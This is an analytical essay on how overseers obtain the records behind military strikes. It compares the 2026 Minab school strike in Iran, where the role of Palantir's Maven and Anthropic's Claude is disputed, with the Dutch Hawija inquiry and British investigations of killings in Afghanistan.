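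Who has the most to explain depends on which of these failures occurred. If the only warning was the note in the unconnected tool, the officers who approved the strike may have had no sign of trouble, and the most responsibility falls on those who left the two systems unconnected for years. If the platform displayed warnings, someone in early 2026 could have seen that the intelligence needed rechecking and went ahead anyway. Both failures may have occurred. But nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, who may not be neutral. CENTCOM officers have reason to blame the agency's database, and intelligence officials have reason to blame CENTCOM for ignoring the alerts. Outsiders don't have the database's edit history or the platform's alert log, which would let them check both accounts.

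### Two accounts of AI's part

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. In the Iran war it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and drew up options for the attack, including which munitions to use. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these functions at a Palantir conference in March. Albergotti adds that Maven can suggest targets and help to rank them, and that it takes in material from language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which summarises documents. Maven is therefore an AI decision-support system, but it could have done most of these tasks at Minab without having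 chosen the school as a target.

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were at fault. The Guard compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the US had built up over decades. Analysts then missed the new walls in the satellite images, and either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

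The other account reportedly comes from the Pentagon's own investigators. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that their unreleased report blames an overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and out-of-date imagery. This account deserves more weight than Albergotti's article, which appeared only 18 days after the strike, but it is a second-hand summary of a document the public can't read. The phrase "overreliance on AI" also doesn't identify which program staff relied on, or for what.

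The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A person may have listed the compound as a target years ago, and in 2026 staff may have relied on fast software and attacked it without rechecking the entry. The US said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably prepared many of those strikes in advance, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on Minab, but it suggests why staff might have seen a request to recheck old intelligence as a nuisance. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned Albergotti of the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

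Some targeting experts instead want more automation. According to The Decoder, they suggest that software could compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to review. That might well have made up for the lost note. But if CNN's sources are right, the platform was already flagging the old intelligence, and another alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

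### An investigation that reports to the commander

In March the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that CENTCOM had appointed a general to carry out a command investigation, and promised to share the truth "when we have it", as FOX 5 DC's *Iran girls school bombing* reports. In this internal military procedure, a commander appoints an officer to interview witnesses, collect documents and submit findings. The commander can approve the findings, change them or order more work. The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Such an investigator can probably see more of the decision trail than any outsider, but reports to the commander, whose headquarters had directed this strike.

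CENTCOM had the findings by April, according to Egypt Independent. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Cooper also testified that month that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, and he promised to publish the findings when the work was done. His description of the site is questionable because satellite images show walls and separate entrances. In July a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was still "ongoing".

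These statements can both be true, because an investigation can stay open for as long as the commander wants more work on it. Hegseth had said in March that this one would take "as long as necessary". The command can therefore keep a report from Congress for months without refusing to hand it over.

Officials gave two explanations for the delay. One official, cited by Egypt Independent, said CENTCOM needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved many layers. Another told CNN that "CENTCOM locked down the investigation, blocked anyone from looking into it", as quoted by Crust News. CNN also reported in July that the Pentagon had still not ordered the standard intelligence review. This is hard to reconcile with the first explanation, because if the cause was years of bad intelligence data, a review by intelligence specialists was the obvious next step, and four months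 was a long time to wait before ordering one.

Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the congressional elections of 3 November at the earliest, although the report had been nearly finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also reported this. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November. In Bovens's account of parliamentary government, the chain of accountability ends with the voters, but American voters chose a new House and a third of the Senate without seeing the report.

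### What members of Congress could ask for, and what they could demand

The first formal requests came within two weeks of the strike. On 11 March, 46 senators, none of them Republican, wrote to Hegseth (Office of Sen. Peters, 2026). They asked what level of command had authorised the attack, what analysis had established the building's purpose, and when it was completed. They also asked whether planners had used AI tools and requested the procedures for verifying AI-generated targets. The next day, more than 120 House Democrats sent their own letter (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They asked whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked it. The deadlines for replies were 18 and 20 March.

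A proper decision log would contain the answers to several of these questions, each in a single line. But the only documents the members requested were the verification procedures, so for everything else, even a complete reply would have given them only the Pentagon's own description of its records.

The signatories also could not compel a reply, because a letter from members of Congress has no legal force, however many sign it. The House signatories included Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, but Republicans held the majority in both chambers and therefore chaired the committees. A committee can issue a subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify, but normally only if the chair decides to or a majority votes for it. If an official refuses, the full chamber can vote to hold the official in contempt. The Justice Department, which is part of the same executive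 branch as the Pentagon, then decides whether to prosecute. A committee may be able to sue instead, but such cases can outlast the Congress that brought them.

A 1928 statute lets a minority of the oversight committee in either chamber request information from a government agency, which "shall" supply it. The request needs seven members in the House or five in the Senate. The statute doesn't cover the armed services committees, and it is unclear whether members can enforce it in court. The Supreme Court agreed in 2023 to hear a case on that question, but the members dropped their suit before the Court ruled. Neither of the March letters invoked the statute.

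On 13 July, four months after those letters, more than two dozen senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the Pentagon a week to disclose its findings. Stewart and Ali quote their view that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting of what happened". The senators also wanted a briefing and a plan to prevent a repetition. Asking for an unclassified version was sensible, because Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*, a repost of an NBC News report, had raised the possibility in June that the military would classify the investigation, which would greatly restrict access to it. The Pentagon could not use classification as an excuse to withhold an unclassified version, though that version would still be a summary it had edited.

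The Senate Armed Services Committee had tried a stronger method in the annual defence bill in June. Its draft would have barred Hegseth from spending more than 25 per cent of the secretary's travel funds until he handed over "unredacted civilian harm investigations", including the one on Minab, with "all relevant supporting documents". Newsday's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports that senators from both parties supported the condition. The committee passed its version of the bill by 18 votes to 9 (Defense News, 2026).

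This was the best request Congress made in the case. The supporting documents could include much of the record of how the strike was decided, and committee members could read them without relying on the Pentagon's summary. The penalty was fairly mild, though, and there is some reason to doubt it would work. In the same bill, senators demanded unedited video of American strikes on boats near Venezuela, which lawmakers had already sought in the previous year's defence bill.

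On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the committee's bill and the bill the House passed in July. Negotiators can drop a condition that appears in only one of the two bills. Until the condition becomes law, the committees cannot use it to restrict Hegseth's travel money.

Lawmakers also proposed broader rules for military AI. The Senate committee adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly intended to require "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The House committee wanted the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for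 Targeting and Planning*. In June Gillibrand introduced a separate Senate bill, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which covers the Defense Department.

A rule that a human must be responsible is of limited use if nobody has to keep a record of who that person was. The House Armed Services Committee included an incident-reporting programme in its bill, which might come closer to what an overseer needs. Its usefulness in a case like Minab would depend largely on whether a strike on old coordinates counts as an AI incident. It would not on Palantir's account, though it might on the investigators' reported account.

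### The Inspector General's right of access

The senators sent a copy of their March letter to Platte Moring, the Defense Department's Inspector General, who can open an inquiry without a committee majority. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives the office a right to see the department's records, and the office reports to both Congress and the secretary. Of the overseers in this case, it comes closest to having a real right of access.

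Under an exception for defence, the act lets the secretary stop an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence matters or certain other secrets, if the secretary decides that this is necessary for national security. Most records of how a strike was decided would fall into one of those categories. If the secretary uses this power, the Inspector General must inform congressional committees within 30 days and the secretary must then send them reasons, so Congress would at least know that the inquiry had been stopped.

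Officials who obstruct an inquiry informally have no such duty to explain. In May 2026 the Inspector General published a report that found the department's work to reduce civilian harm largely "inactive". According to ProPublica, the report stated that defence leaders had "withheld access" to the tools that track this work. The inquiry covered the staff whose job is to prevent strikes like the one at Minab, though not that strike itself. Current and former personnel told ProPublica that the department had cut the programme by about 90 per cent before the war.

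An inspector who can't see a safety programme's tracking tools has little reason to expect easier access to a classified target folder. Ten Democratic lawmakers took up the report and sent Hegseth another letter, asking why the department had not cooperated. It contained 20 questions and set a deadline of 9 July, but like the March letters, it could not compel an answer.

### Records in the suppliers' hands

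Some of the evidence about Maven and Claude may be outside the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a Bloomberg interview in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amnesty International USA complained that the public learned nothing more from this about AI in the targeting decision, and that Amodei had been quick to shift the blame to the military.

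Amodei's answer is plausible. When armed forces run a commercial model on a classified network, staff's prompts and the model's answers normally stay on that network, and the supplier may never see them. The supplier should still have the model's version history, test results, a list of known faults and its correspondence with the customer. The military would hold the prompts, the documents the software fetched, its outputs and the record of what staff clicked. Who holds what depends on the contract and on who maintains the system. Palantir, which supplies the whole targeting platform, may well hold more than Anthropic, which supplies one component.

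An inspector who wanted to know whether Claude had summarised a file on the Minab compound would have to start with the military's records. If those records contained such a summary, the inspector might need Anthropic's help to find out whether the model tended to leave out dates or doubts, and to rerun the version from 28 February, if anyone had kept it.

The Pentagon can request a supplier's records through the contract. The Inspector General can subpoena documents from a company and testimony from people who are not federal employees, although the secretary can veto these subpoenas on national-security grounds. A congressional committee can also subpoena a company, which has a weaker basis for refusing than a government department. But a contractor can't lawfully decide on its own to hand over classified material. Under originator control, it would have to refer the committee back to the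 Pentagon.

Lawmakers in the minority can ask the companies for information, as they ask the Pentagon, but cannot compel them to provide it. Asking may work for unclassified matters such as test results or the limits of approved use, since a company can choose to answer. It will not reveal what an analyst typed into Maven in February. Relatives of the dead could sue in American courts, but the government may invoke state secrets.

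### What the full trail could settle

If an overseer obtained the complete decision trail, including the alert logs and the old database entries, some of the disputes about Minab would probably end quickly.

| Disputed point | Record that bears on it | Could it settle the point? |
|---|---|---|
| Did software or a person first list the building as a target? | Edit history of the database and target folder | Yes, if the history goes back far enough |
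| Did anyone in 2026 open the analyst's note? | Access log of the unconnected tool | Yes, if the tool kept one |
| Did warnings reach a person, and who went ahead? | Alert log, with each user's code | Yes for the sequence of events, but not for the reasons |
| At what level did somebody approve the strike? | Approval entry and the document delegating authority | Yes |
| How many missiles did US forces aim at the school? | Launch orders and mission data | Yes, though the number that hit it needs other evidence |
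| How many people died? | Burial and hospital records in Minab | No, because this evidence is in Iran |

It is harder to establish whether staff relied too heavily on AI. The log could show that an analyst accepted a target in 20 seconds without opening the image, but not what the analyst would have done with slower software. An overseer would learn more by comparing Minab with other strikes from the same day. If staff had dismissed the same warning for hundreds of targets, that would point to a habit or an instruction, whereas dismissing it only at Minab would look more like one person's lapse. The senators' travel-fund condition covered the Minab investigation and three investigations of 2025 strikes in Yemen, so it would not have produced the records for this comparison.

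The trail would also leave the legal judgement open. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime at Minab, Crust News reports. The mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and judged the failure to keep the target data current to be something worse than negligence. The State Department rejected the mission's report as lacking credibility. Much of this disagreement is about what American staff knew, and the Pentagon's records would be the best available evidence of that. An alert log would help the American case if it showed that no warning reached the people who approved the strike, and would badly damage it if it showed that a named officer had dismissed several warnings. Even then, a court would have to decide whether that officer's conduct was criminal.

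## The Hawija air strike, 2015: a Dutch commission and the video reported as overwritten

The Dutch parliament got further over a 2015 air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija than Congress has over Minab. The government appointed an outside commission, and the Ministry of Defence was supposed to give it all the information the commission considered necessary. The commission asked for a video of the damage for almost two years before the ministry replied, in November 2022, that the video no longer existed. Two Dutch air bases had copies at the time. The case predates AI targeting, but any overseer who has to request records of a decision from the force that keeps them could face the same problem.

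### What happened, and when parliament heard

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses in Hawija where Islamic State built car bombs. They flew from Jordan as part of an American-led coalition, which directed its air operations from Qatar. Planners had calculated that no civilians would die, but the bombs set off a large quantity of explosives that the intelligence services had missed. At least 70 civilians died in and around an industrial zone where people also lived.

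The commander of the Dutch detachment in Jordan phoned The Hague within hours of the strike to report possible civilian deaths. On 9 June staff briefed the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, and showed her a short video. Three days later an American assessment found it credible that civilians had died. Yet the public learned only in 2019 that Dutch aircraft had carried out the strike and that at least 70 civilians had died. In the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament of 13 February, a later minister recalled that the cabinet had apologised for giving the house incorrect and incomplete information.

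Article 68 of the Dutch constitution requires ministers to provide the information that even a single member of parliament requests, unless doing so would conflict with the interest of the state. Minority members of the US Congress have no comparable right. But the minister is the first to decide whether the exception applies, and can pass on only what the ministry finds.

In May 2020 the lower house voted unanimously for an inquiry, and in November the cabinet appointed a commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. The Sorgdrager Commission, as it is usually known, published its main report on 27 January 2025. A year later it published an addendum that recounts its search for the video (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026).

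### A commission that could only ask

The decision that set up the commission allowed it to approach people and institutions directly and request any cooperation it reasonably needed. It could neither hear witnesses under oath nor compel anyone to hand over documents. A Dutch parliamentary committee of inquiry can do both, and the German parliament used similar powers after the Kunduz air strike of 2009.

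The commission asked the military intelligence service for its correspondence with the chief of defence about the quality of targeting intelligence. The service refused because it thought it had already answered every question. The commission disagreed but could only note the refusal in its report. Many of the papers arrived in 2025, after the video had embarrassed the ministry, but the chief of defence's reply to a central proposal was still missing.

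One of these papers concerns a strike in October 2014, about which a Dutch officer in Qatar remarked that he had to trust the American estimate of civilian harm because he wasn't allowed to see the calculation. The Dutch therefore never held part of the decision record for their own strikes. The main American investigation of Hawija was complete in September 2015, but the ministry received it only in January 2016, after several requests and without its 24 annexes. The ministry obtained the annexes in 2020, after journalists had forced their release under American freedom-of-information law. Until then, even a commission with access to every Dutch archive could not have read them there.

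### How a saved video became an overwritten one

The morning after the strike, a Dutch F-16 returning from another mission filmed Hawija. Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026), the report of a second outside commission, led by the former chief prosecutor Harm Brouwer, reconstructs what happened to the recording. Less than an hour after the aircraft landed, somebody in Jordan saved a clip of 4 minutes and 25 seconds in a subfolder of the attack mission's folder. The subfolder was labelled "BDA" (battle damage assessment), and the file name included the words "THE DAY AFTER". Copies of the whole folder later went to the air bases at Leeuwarden and Volkel.

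| Date | What the ministry told the Sorgdrager Commission | Where the video was |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2021 | Officers at Volkel denied that the morning flight had taken place | Leeuwarden and Volkel, where staff could open it in the briefing room |
| 5 October 2021 | A list of requested items marked the footage "present (classified)" | Leeuwarden and Volkel |
| 16 November 2022 | The footage did not exist, because new data had overwritten it | Leeuwarden and Volkel |
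| November 2024 | Nothing | Leeuwarden, Volkel and the ministry's central archive in Rijswijk |

The false answer resulted from a badly worded request. In June 2022 an officer at the ministry's operations directorate was preparing for a lawsuit brought by survivors and relatives. He asked staff at Leeuwarden for everything they had on the strike, including information on the morning flight, but excluded "weapon system video" because he already had footage of the attack. So the staff most probably left out the entire video folder. He received no footage and concluded that no footage of the morning flight had survived.

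In November a colleague asked him about the commission's request. He replied that the images did not exist and that the data had been "overwritten" the next day. As an experienced F-16 pilot, he knew that each flight records over any footage not yet copied from the aircraft's recorder. He inferred his answer from that practice and from his failure to find the file, but he stated it as fact. Five days later the colleague passed the answer on to the commission, adding that the footage had offered no new insights.

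The commission considered the answer that the footage had been overwritten improbable. An internal ministry memo from 2016 described what the morning flight had revealed, the ministry's list had marked the footage as present for more than a year, and several servicemen said they had watched it. The commission published the answer alongside the contrary testimony but could not pursue the question further.

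Others had a chance to correct the mistake. In early 2023 an employee compiling a public list of Dutch strikes came across the video but didn't know anyone was looking for it. In February 2025 the new minister, Ruben Brekelmans, asked at Volkel whether there was any more relevant footage, and staff repeated that it had been overwritten, although the folder was available on the base. The commission itself already had a six-second clip of the morning flight, but when the central archive pointed to it in October 2022, the commission replied that this was not the footage it meant.

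The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported on the missing video on 24 March 2025, quoting an unnamed senior official who did not believe anyone had destroyed it. The ministry found it two days later, and Brekelmans told parliament on 27 March.

### What the commission saw

On 31 March the commission watched the video at the ministry. The pilot had filmed in daylight and clear weather. The explosion had flattened the entire industrial zone, well beyond the warehouses, destroyed part of the nearest residential district and damaged other districts. In a letter to the minister on 2 April, the commission sharpened several of its conclusions but kept its main one, that the intelligence had been inadequate and commanders had knowingly taken risks.

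- The detachment commander should have put his suspicion of civilian deaths in the after-action report, the form that goes to the public prosecutor after every use of weapons.
- If he had done so, and had mentioned the damage to homes, prosecutors would have opened an inquiry at once.
- The 2016 memo gave a false picture of the damage, which it put at a few dozen buildings within the industrial complex.
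- The ministry had cooperated too little and had misinformed the commission about the video. The commission could not yet tell whether this was deliberate.

The commission reopened its inquiry in May and then discovered that the ministry had also withheld the original recordings of the attack. In 2021 the commission had instead received an edited video of 2 minutes and 17 seconds, which included 26 seconds from the morning flight but left out the damage to the residential districts. On the original recordings, the commission heard the pilots for the first time, calling the explosion "huge" and "not normal".

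In its addendum, the Sorgdrager Commission concluded that everyone involved, including the minister, Hennis-Plasschaert, must have realised it was extremely likely that civilians had died. This seems harsh on her as far as the video is concerned, because she had seen only the edited version. The commission's milder criticism, that she should have informed parliament in confidence instead of waiting for the Americans to finish their investigations, is easier to accept.

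Three outside investigators challenged the finding about the commander and cleared him in December 2025, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's February letter. They examined more than 500 after-action reports from 2014 to 2016 and found a suspicion of civilian deaths in only one. Commanders consistently reported only what they or a coalition partner had been able to observe. The investigators judged that the morning video gave no reason to depart from this practice, because it showed nothing that pointed to civilian deaths.

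The commission is more convincing on that last point. A partly destroyed residential district is a reason to suspect deaths even if no bodies are visible, and military instructions required commanders to report suspicions. The investigators are more convincing on personal blame, because the commander had followed the usual practice and had told The Hague of his suspicion by telephone. For an overseer, the figure of one in 500 is more worrying than the commander's conduct, because prosecutors relied on these forms to decide which strikes to investigate, and commanders almost never used them to report a suspicion.

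### What the prosecutors had when they closed the case

The after-action report reached the public prosecutor on 29 June 2015. It mentioned considerable damage to buildings but no civilian casualties. Prosecutors took no further action until February 2016, eight months after the strike, when the ministry sent them the American investigations and they opened a fact-finding inquiry.

By the time prosecutors closed that inquiry in November 2017, they had also received the edited video and the ministry's 2016 memo. According to the Brouwer Commission, the ministry did not tell them that the video was a compilation, and they did not notice. They concluded there was nothing further to investigate, and in February 2018 they told the ministry they would not prosecute.

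The memo had mentioned the morning flight, so the prosecutors had a lead to the full recording, but the Brouwer Commission's reconstruction records no request from them for it. Dutch prosecutors can seize evidence when they suspect a crime, a power the Sorgdrager Commission lacked, but this is of little use if they believe they already have the footage.

### Whether to show the video to parliament

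For years the ministry refused to release any footage of the strike. In February 2020 it rejected freedom-of-information requests under a general policy based on a 2018 ruling by the Council of State, the highest administrative court, about footage of another Dutch strike. In October it refused parliament's request to publish the footage, saying it contained operational information that mattered for current and future air operations. In 2022 it argued in the lawsuit that disclosure was irrelevant to the legal question and could strain cooperation with allies.

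Some of these reasons may have been sound, but in 2020 the staff applied the general policy without opening the mission folder. If they had been required to judge this particular footage, they would have had to look for it, and might well have found the morning video before the Sorgdrager Commission started work.

Within days of the discovery, the ministry found a way to release the video. It published a version with some of the military and technical data covered. The commission urged the minister to declassify the video and show it to parliament in public, and on 16 April the committees for defence and foreign affairs watched it at a partly public briefing. The covered version was a reasonable compromise for the public, but the commission found such footage hard to assess and asked for the uncovered originals. An overseer with the right clearances should get the originals in a closed inspection,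 even if everybody else sees an edited copy.

The defence committee also asked what the minister had done about the video and when. In reply, the Ministerie van Defensie (2025) sent parliament a timeline on 11 April. In it, Brekelmans said the video was found during a wider search for the lawsuit, whereas on 27 March he had said it was found because of questions he asked after *de Volkskrant* approached the ministry. The Brouwer Commission also heard two versions and did not settle the matter.

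### Why the commission could not test the answer

The Sorgdrager Commission concluded that officials and soldiers had obstructed its fact-finding and had been unwilling to help. But the Brouwer Commission found no sign of intent and attributed the failure to misunderstandings, staff changes and poor organisation.

Brouwer gives the stronger account of what happened to the video file, because his commission could search the ministry's data systems and use the log files of the video-editing software. The clumsy request of June 2022 looks much more like an honest mistake than a cover-up. However, Brouwer could not find out who opened the subfolder with the video at Volkel on 9 March 2023, or why. His commission also could not check all of Sorgdrager's evidence, because the Sorgdrager Commission, following its own rules, had destroyed its approved interview records four weeks after publication.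 When the Sorgdrager Commission reopened the case, it had only a summary of the interviews by theme. Oversight commissions expect others to keep complete records, and they should keep their own for longer than this.

An honest mistake does not excuse the ministry's lack of effort, but it affects which powers would have helped. A power to demand documents would probably have failed, because an officer who believed the video was gone would have given the same reply to a formal order. Questioning him under oath might have worked better, because somebody could have asked how he knew, and he would have had to explain that he had inferred it. In its April letter, the commission recommended that the next inquiry be able to question soldiers under oath.

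A right to search would have been the commission's most useful power. The commission had planned its first visit for Leeuwarden, but the ministry moved it to Volkel and offered to bring classified material there. The commission saw only what staff chose to show it. With access to the attack mission's folder at either base, it would very probably have found a file called "THE DAY AFTER" on the first day. Because it had to ask the ministry to search its own archive, the commission could not test the answer that nothing existed, even though it doubted that answer.

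If a state will not let outsiders search, the overseer can at least demand a signed account of every unsuccessful search, listing the servers, the search terms and who searched. Brekelmans later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that a 2022 request had not turned up the video. A signed account of that request would have shown that it excluded weapon system video. A sealed record from June 2015 would have proved that the file had once existed, though not where it was.

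The overseer also needs a list of every place where records may be kept. The commission asked for one in January 2021 and never got a coherent answer. For an AI decision-support system, the list should include the suppliers.

### Mission archiving since the discovery

The detachment's other records were also badly kept. The central archive in Rijswijk had tried for seven years to obtain them. In October 2021 the ministry told the commission they were in Rijswijk, and a year later it said they were at the military history institute. The institute's director says they were never there. A USB stick that supposedly held the records contained only strings of digits when the commission opened it. A DVD provided in February 2023 included fire-brigade instructions and purchase orders but nothing specific about the bombing. Soldiers had decided for themselves what counted as mission information, and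 the squadron at Leeuwarden that received the data had no organised way of archiving it before 2021.

In 2022 the newspaper *NRC* reported that the ministry could not find a report on the killing of a civilian in Afghanistan. In response, the ministry began the clean-up, a project to collect data carriers from all its units. It collected the recordings from Leeuwarden in September 2024 and delivered them to the central archive in November. Nobody told the Sorgdrager Commission, which was still at work.

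The Ministerie van Defensie (2026) reports that by June 2026 staff had made the written records of four missions searchable, including the one in Iraq, and were building an internal portal for mission archives. Since July 2024 a separate directorate has supported outside inquiries, and future commissions are to receive information without having to ask for each item. Under a 2020 agreement, the ministry must tell parliament within a week of opening an internal investigation into suspected civilian deaths. It has applied this rule to a 2016 strike in Mosul.

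The government's archive inspectorate, the Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed, judged the rules on archiving still insufficient in the first part of *Missiearchivering*, which it sent to the ministry in June 2026. Many instructions do not comply with the Archives Act, the ministry has no single definition of a mission archive, and it is unclear who is responsible for the records before, during and after a mission. The minister, now Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, accepted all the recommendations.

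A searchable portal would make a mistake like the one in 2022 less likely. But it is meant for authorised staff, and the ministry did not promise in either of its 2026 letters to parliament that outside commissions could search it themselves. The inspectorate is examining the archives of completed missions and expects to report in the first half of 2027.

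## Killings in Afghanistan: British military police and Australia's Inspector-General

The Dutch commission on Hawija had to ask a ministry to search its own archive. British military police investigating alleged murders in Afghanistan had powers of arrest and search, but a contractor permanently deleted data from a special forces server before they had a copy. In Australia, an inquiry under the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force established far more about similar allegations, partly because soldiers had to answer its questions. Both cases involved raids by soldiers and reports written by people, without AI, so they are evidence here only of how investigators inside a defence system obtain records and testimony.

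### Doubts inside British special forces

Between mid-2010 and mid-2013 British special forces carried out "deliberate detention operations", planned raids to capture suspected insurgents. On 16 February 2011 they raided a compound in Helmand and killed four members of one family. According to the unit's summary, soldiers took two of the men back inside to help search the building, and the men armed themselves with a grenade and a rifle. A surviving relative, Mr Saifullah, heard the shots from outside and alleges murder.

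That same year, officers at special forces headquarters had doubts about 11 raids by one sub-unit. Pughsley's *Report to the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*, a review of the documents by a former chief constable of Kent, describes their concerns. The soldiers reported many more enemy dead than captured weapons. In several reports, a man who had surrendered went back into a building under escort, picked up a weapon and died. One soldier also wrote down a conversation from a training course, in which a colleague reportedly told him that special forces were killing all males of fighting age.

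British law requires a commanding officer to refer a case to the military police if a reasonable person would think a serious offence might have occurred. Pughsley found no such referral in 2011. After another raid that February, in which nine people died, an internal review acknowledged that one or two of them may have been civilians. A military lawyer saw no grounds to suspect a crime, and the commander, whose own soldiers had fired, agreed that the police need not investigate.

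### Operation Northmoor and its slow start

The Royal Military Police opened Operation Northmoor in March 2014, after the law firm Leigh Day had brought claims on behalf of Afghans. It eventually covered 675 complaints from 159 people, mostly about detention, and one of its teams dealt with the alleged killings. The force is outside the special forces' chain of command, but its head, the provost marshal, is an army officer. In 2011 the Court of Appeal had ruled that a team investigating abuse in Iraq was not independent enough, because it included military police whose branch had been involved there. *Operation NORTHMOOR Executive Summary* (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan), the military police's own account, records that the provost marshal considered this ruling and decided that the benefits of keeping the case outweighed the risks.

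The investigators waited a long time for basic information, premises and staff. They received the note of the training-course conversation in June 2015 and the names of the soldiers on the raids in March 2016, two years after they had started. They had no fully working base until August 2016. The executive summary describes Northmoor as "fully resourced throughout its existence", but also shows that it began with nine people and that most of the extra staff arrived only in 2016. Pughsley's judgement that the lack of resources "directly compromised" the investigation fits those dates better.

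Investigators interviewed the soldiers in 2017 and 2018, six or seven years after the raids. Many soldiers said they had been on too many operations to remember a particular one. The man who had written the note refused to sign a witness statement, and the colleague he named denied any knowledge of the conversation. The police had no power to make either of them say more.

### The server that investigators asked to preserve

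Documents and images could have made up for some of these missing memories. Many were on a server at special forces headquarters in Britain, which the public inquiry calls ITS1. The military police had demanded that headquarters preserve all its data, but the BBC reports that a contractor "zeroed" the server in 2016. Specialists can often recover a deleted file, because deletion normally removes only the record of where the file is stored. Zeroing also overwrites the contents. Forces News reports that the police called the deletion "irreversible" and a "direct disobeyance to our demands".

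Leigh Day, which represents the bereaved families, said in a legal submission quoted by Arab News that headquarters staff deleted an unknown quantity of data shortly before investigators arrived to inspect the server. The firm regards the deletion as part of a cover-up. The senior investigator, whom the documents call Captain Wright, was also suspicious. He wrote that headquarters staff had wiped a laptop during an earlier investigation into an alleged killing, in 2010, the day before the police could collect it. He called such timing "coincidental at best".

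Technicians sometimes use zeroing for an innocent purpose, to shrink a virtual disk before they move a system to new equipment. That would not explain why anyone did it while a demand to preserve the data was in force and the investigators had no copy. The inquiry has not yet published a finding on whether the deletion was deliberate obstruction, carelessness or a misunderstanding between headquarters and its contractor.

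The police did not pursue the matter at first. On 25 January 2017 Wright recorded that he had been instructed not to try to recover data from the server, not to act over special forces "deleting potential evidence", and not to investigate a possible offence of perverting the course of justice. He noted that he had warned of the risk of losing evidence and had received no detailed reasons for the instruction.

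His superiors may have intended only a short pause. Retired detectives from Merseyside were reviewing the whole investigation that month, and in February the provost marshal, Brigadier Neal, accepted their recommendations, which included recovering data. But a pause is hard to justify when evidence has just disappeared, because the traces showing who deleted it and how can also be lost.

Back-ups of the server existed all along. Special forces never gave them to the military police, the BBC reports, and the Ministry of Defence later told the public inquiry that there were none. In December 2023 the inquiry held a week of hearings about the deletion, and somebody then came forward with information about where the back-ups were. The *Chair's update* (2025) from the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan describes how the inquiry seized drives holding terabytes of data from special forces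 premises, with support from the Defence Serious Crime Command, a police unit that covers all three services. Specialists made a master copy to preserve the original evidence and a second copy to work on. By November 2025 vetted staff were examining the data. The inquiry has not disclosed how much of the data the contractor erased has survived.

### A faster investigation, and a hurried ending

Starting early helped the same police force in another case. On 18 October 2012 four Afghans died in a raid on the village of Loy Bagh. The military police opened Operation Cestro on 7 December, after a complaint from lawyers and an article in the *Guardian*, and within about three days they had interviewed most of the soldiers who had been on the ground. They identified one soldier as having shot all four, and they noticed that the unit's documents disagreed. Two indicated that insurgents had fired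 first, while a third described the troops as acting pre-emptively against an imminent threat.

In 2014 the police referred that soldier to prosecutors for murder, and a second soldier for neglect of duty. Prosecutors decided in March 2015 that there was too little evidence to charge either. Even so, Cestro got further with the Loy Bagh raid in 17 months than Northmoor did in five years with its main killing cases, none of which it sent to prosecutors for a decision on charges.

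Northmoor closed in July 2019. Investigators had "pursued and exhausted" all proportionate lines of enquiry, according to a draft closing statement. According to Pughsley, three important ones were still open: interviews with Afghan soldiers who had taken part in the raids, the analysis of data and video, and an interview with a British special forces soldier who was due back from deployment the next month. The officer then leading the investigation noted that the provost marshal's timetable had left him too little time to review all the evidence from the Afghan soldiers. Neal was due to brief a minister on 17 July and hand over his post on the 19th. Pughsley, who worked only from documents, found no full record of why Neal closed the case. He repeatedly notes that the officers concerned may be able to explain their decisions.

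### Where the British inquiry stands in late 2026

The public inquiry, led by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave, has powers that Northmoor lacked. It can compel people to attend and to hand over documents, it examines secret evidence in closed hearings, and it publishes summaries of some of that evidence. In September 2025 Haddon-Cave refused the ministry's request to stop publishing any material until the evidence on the raids was complete.

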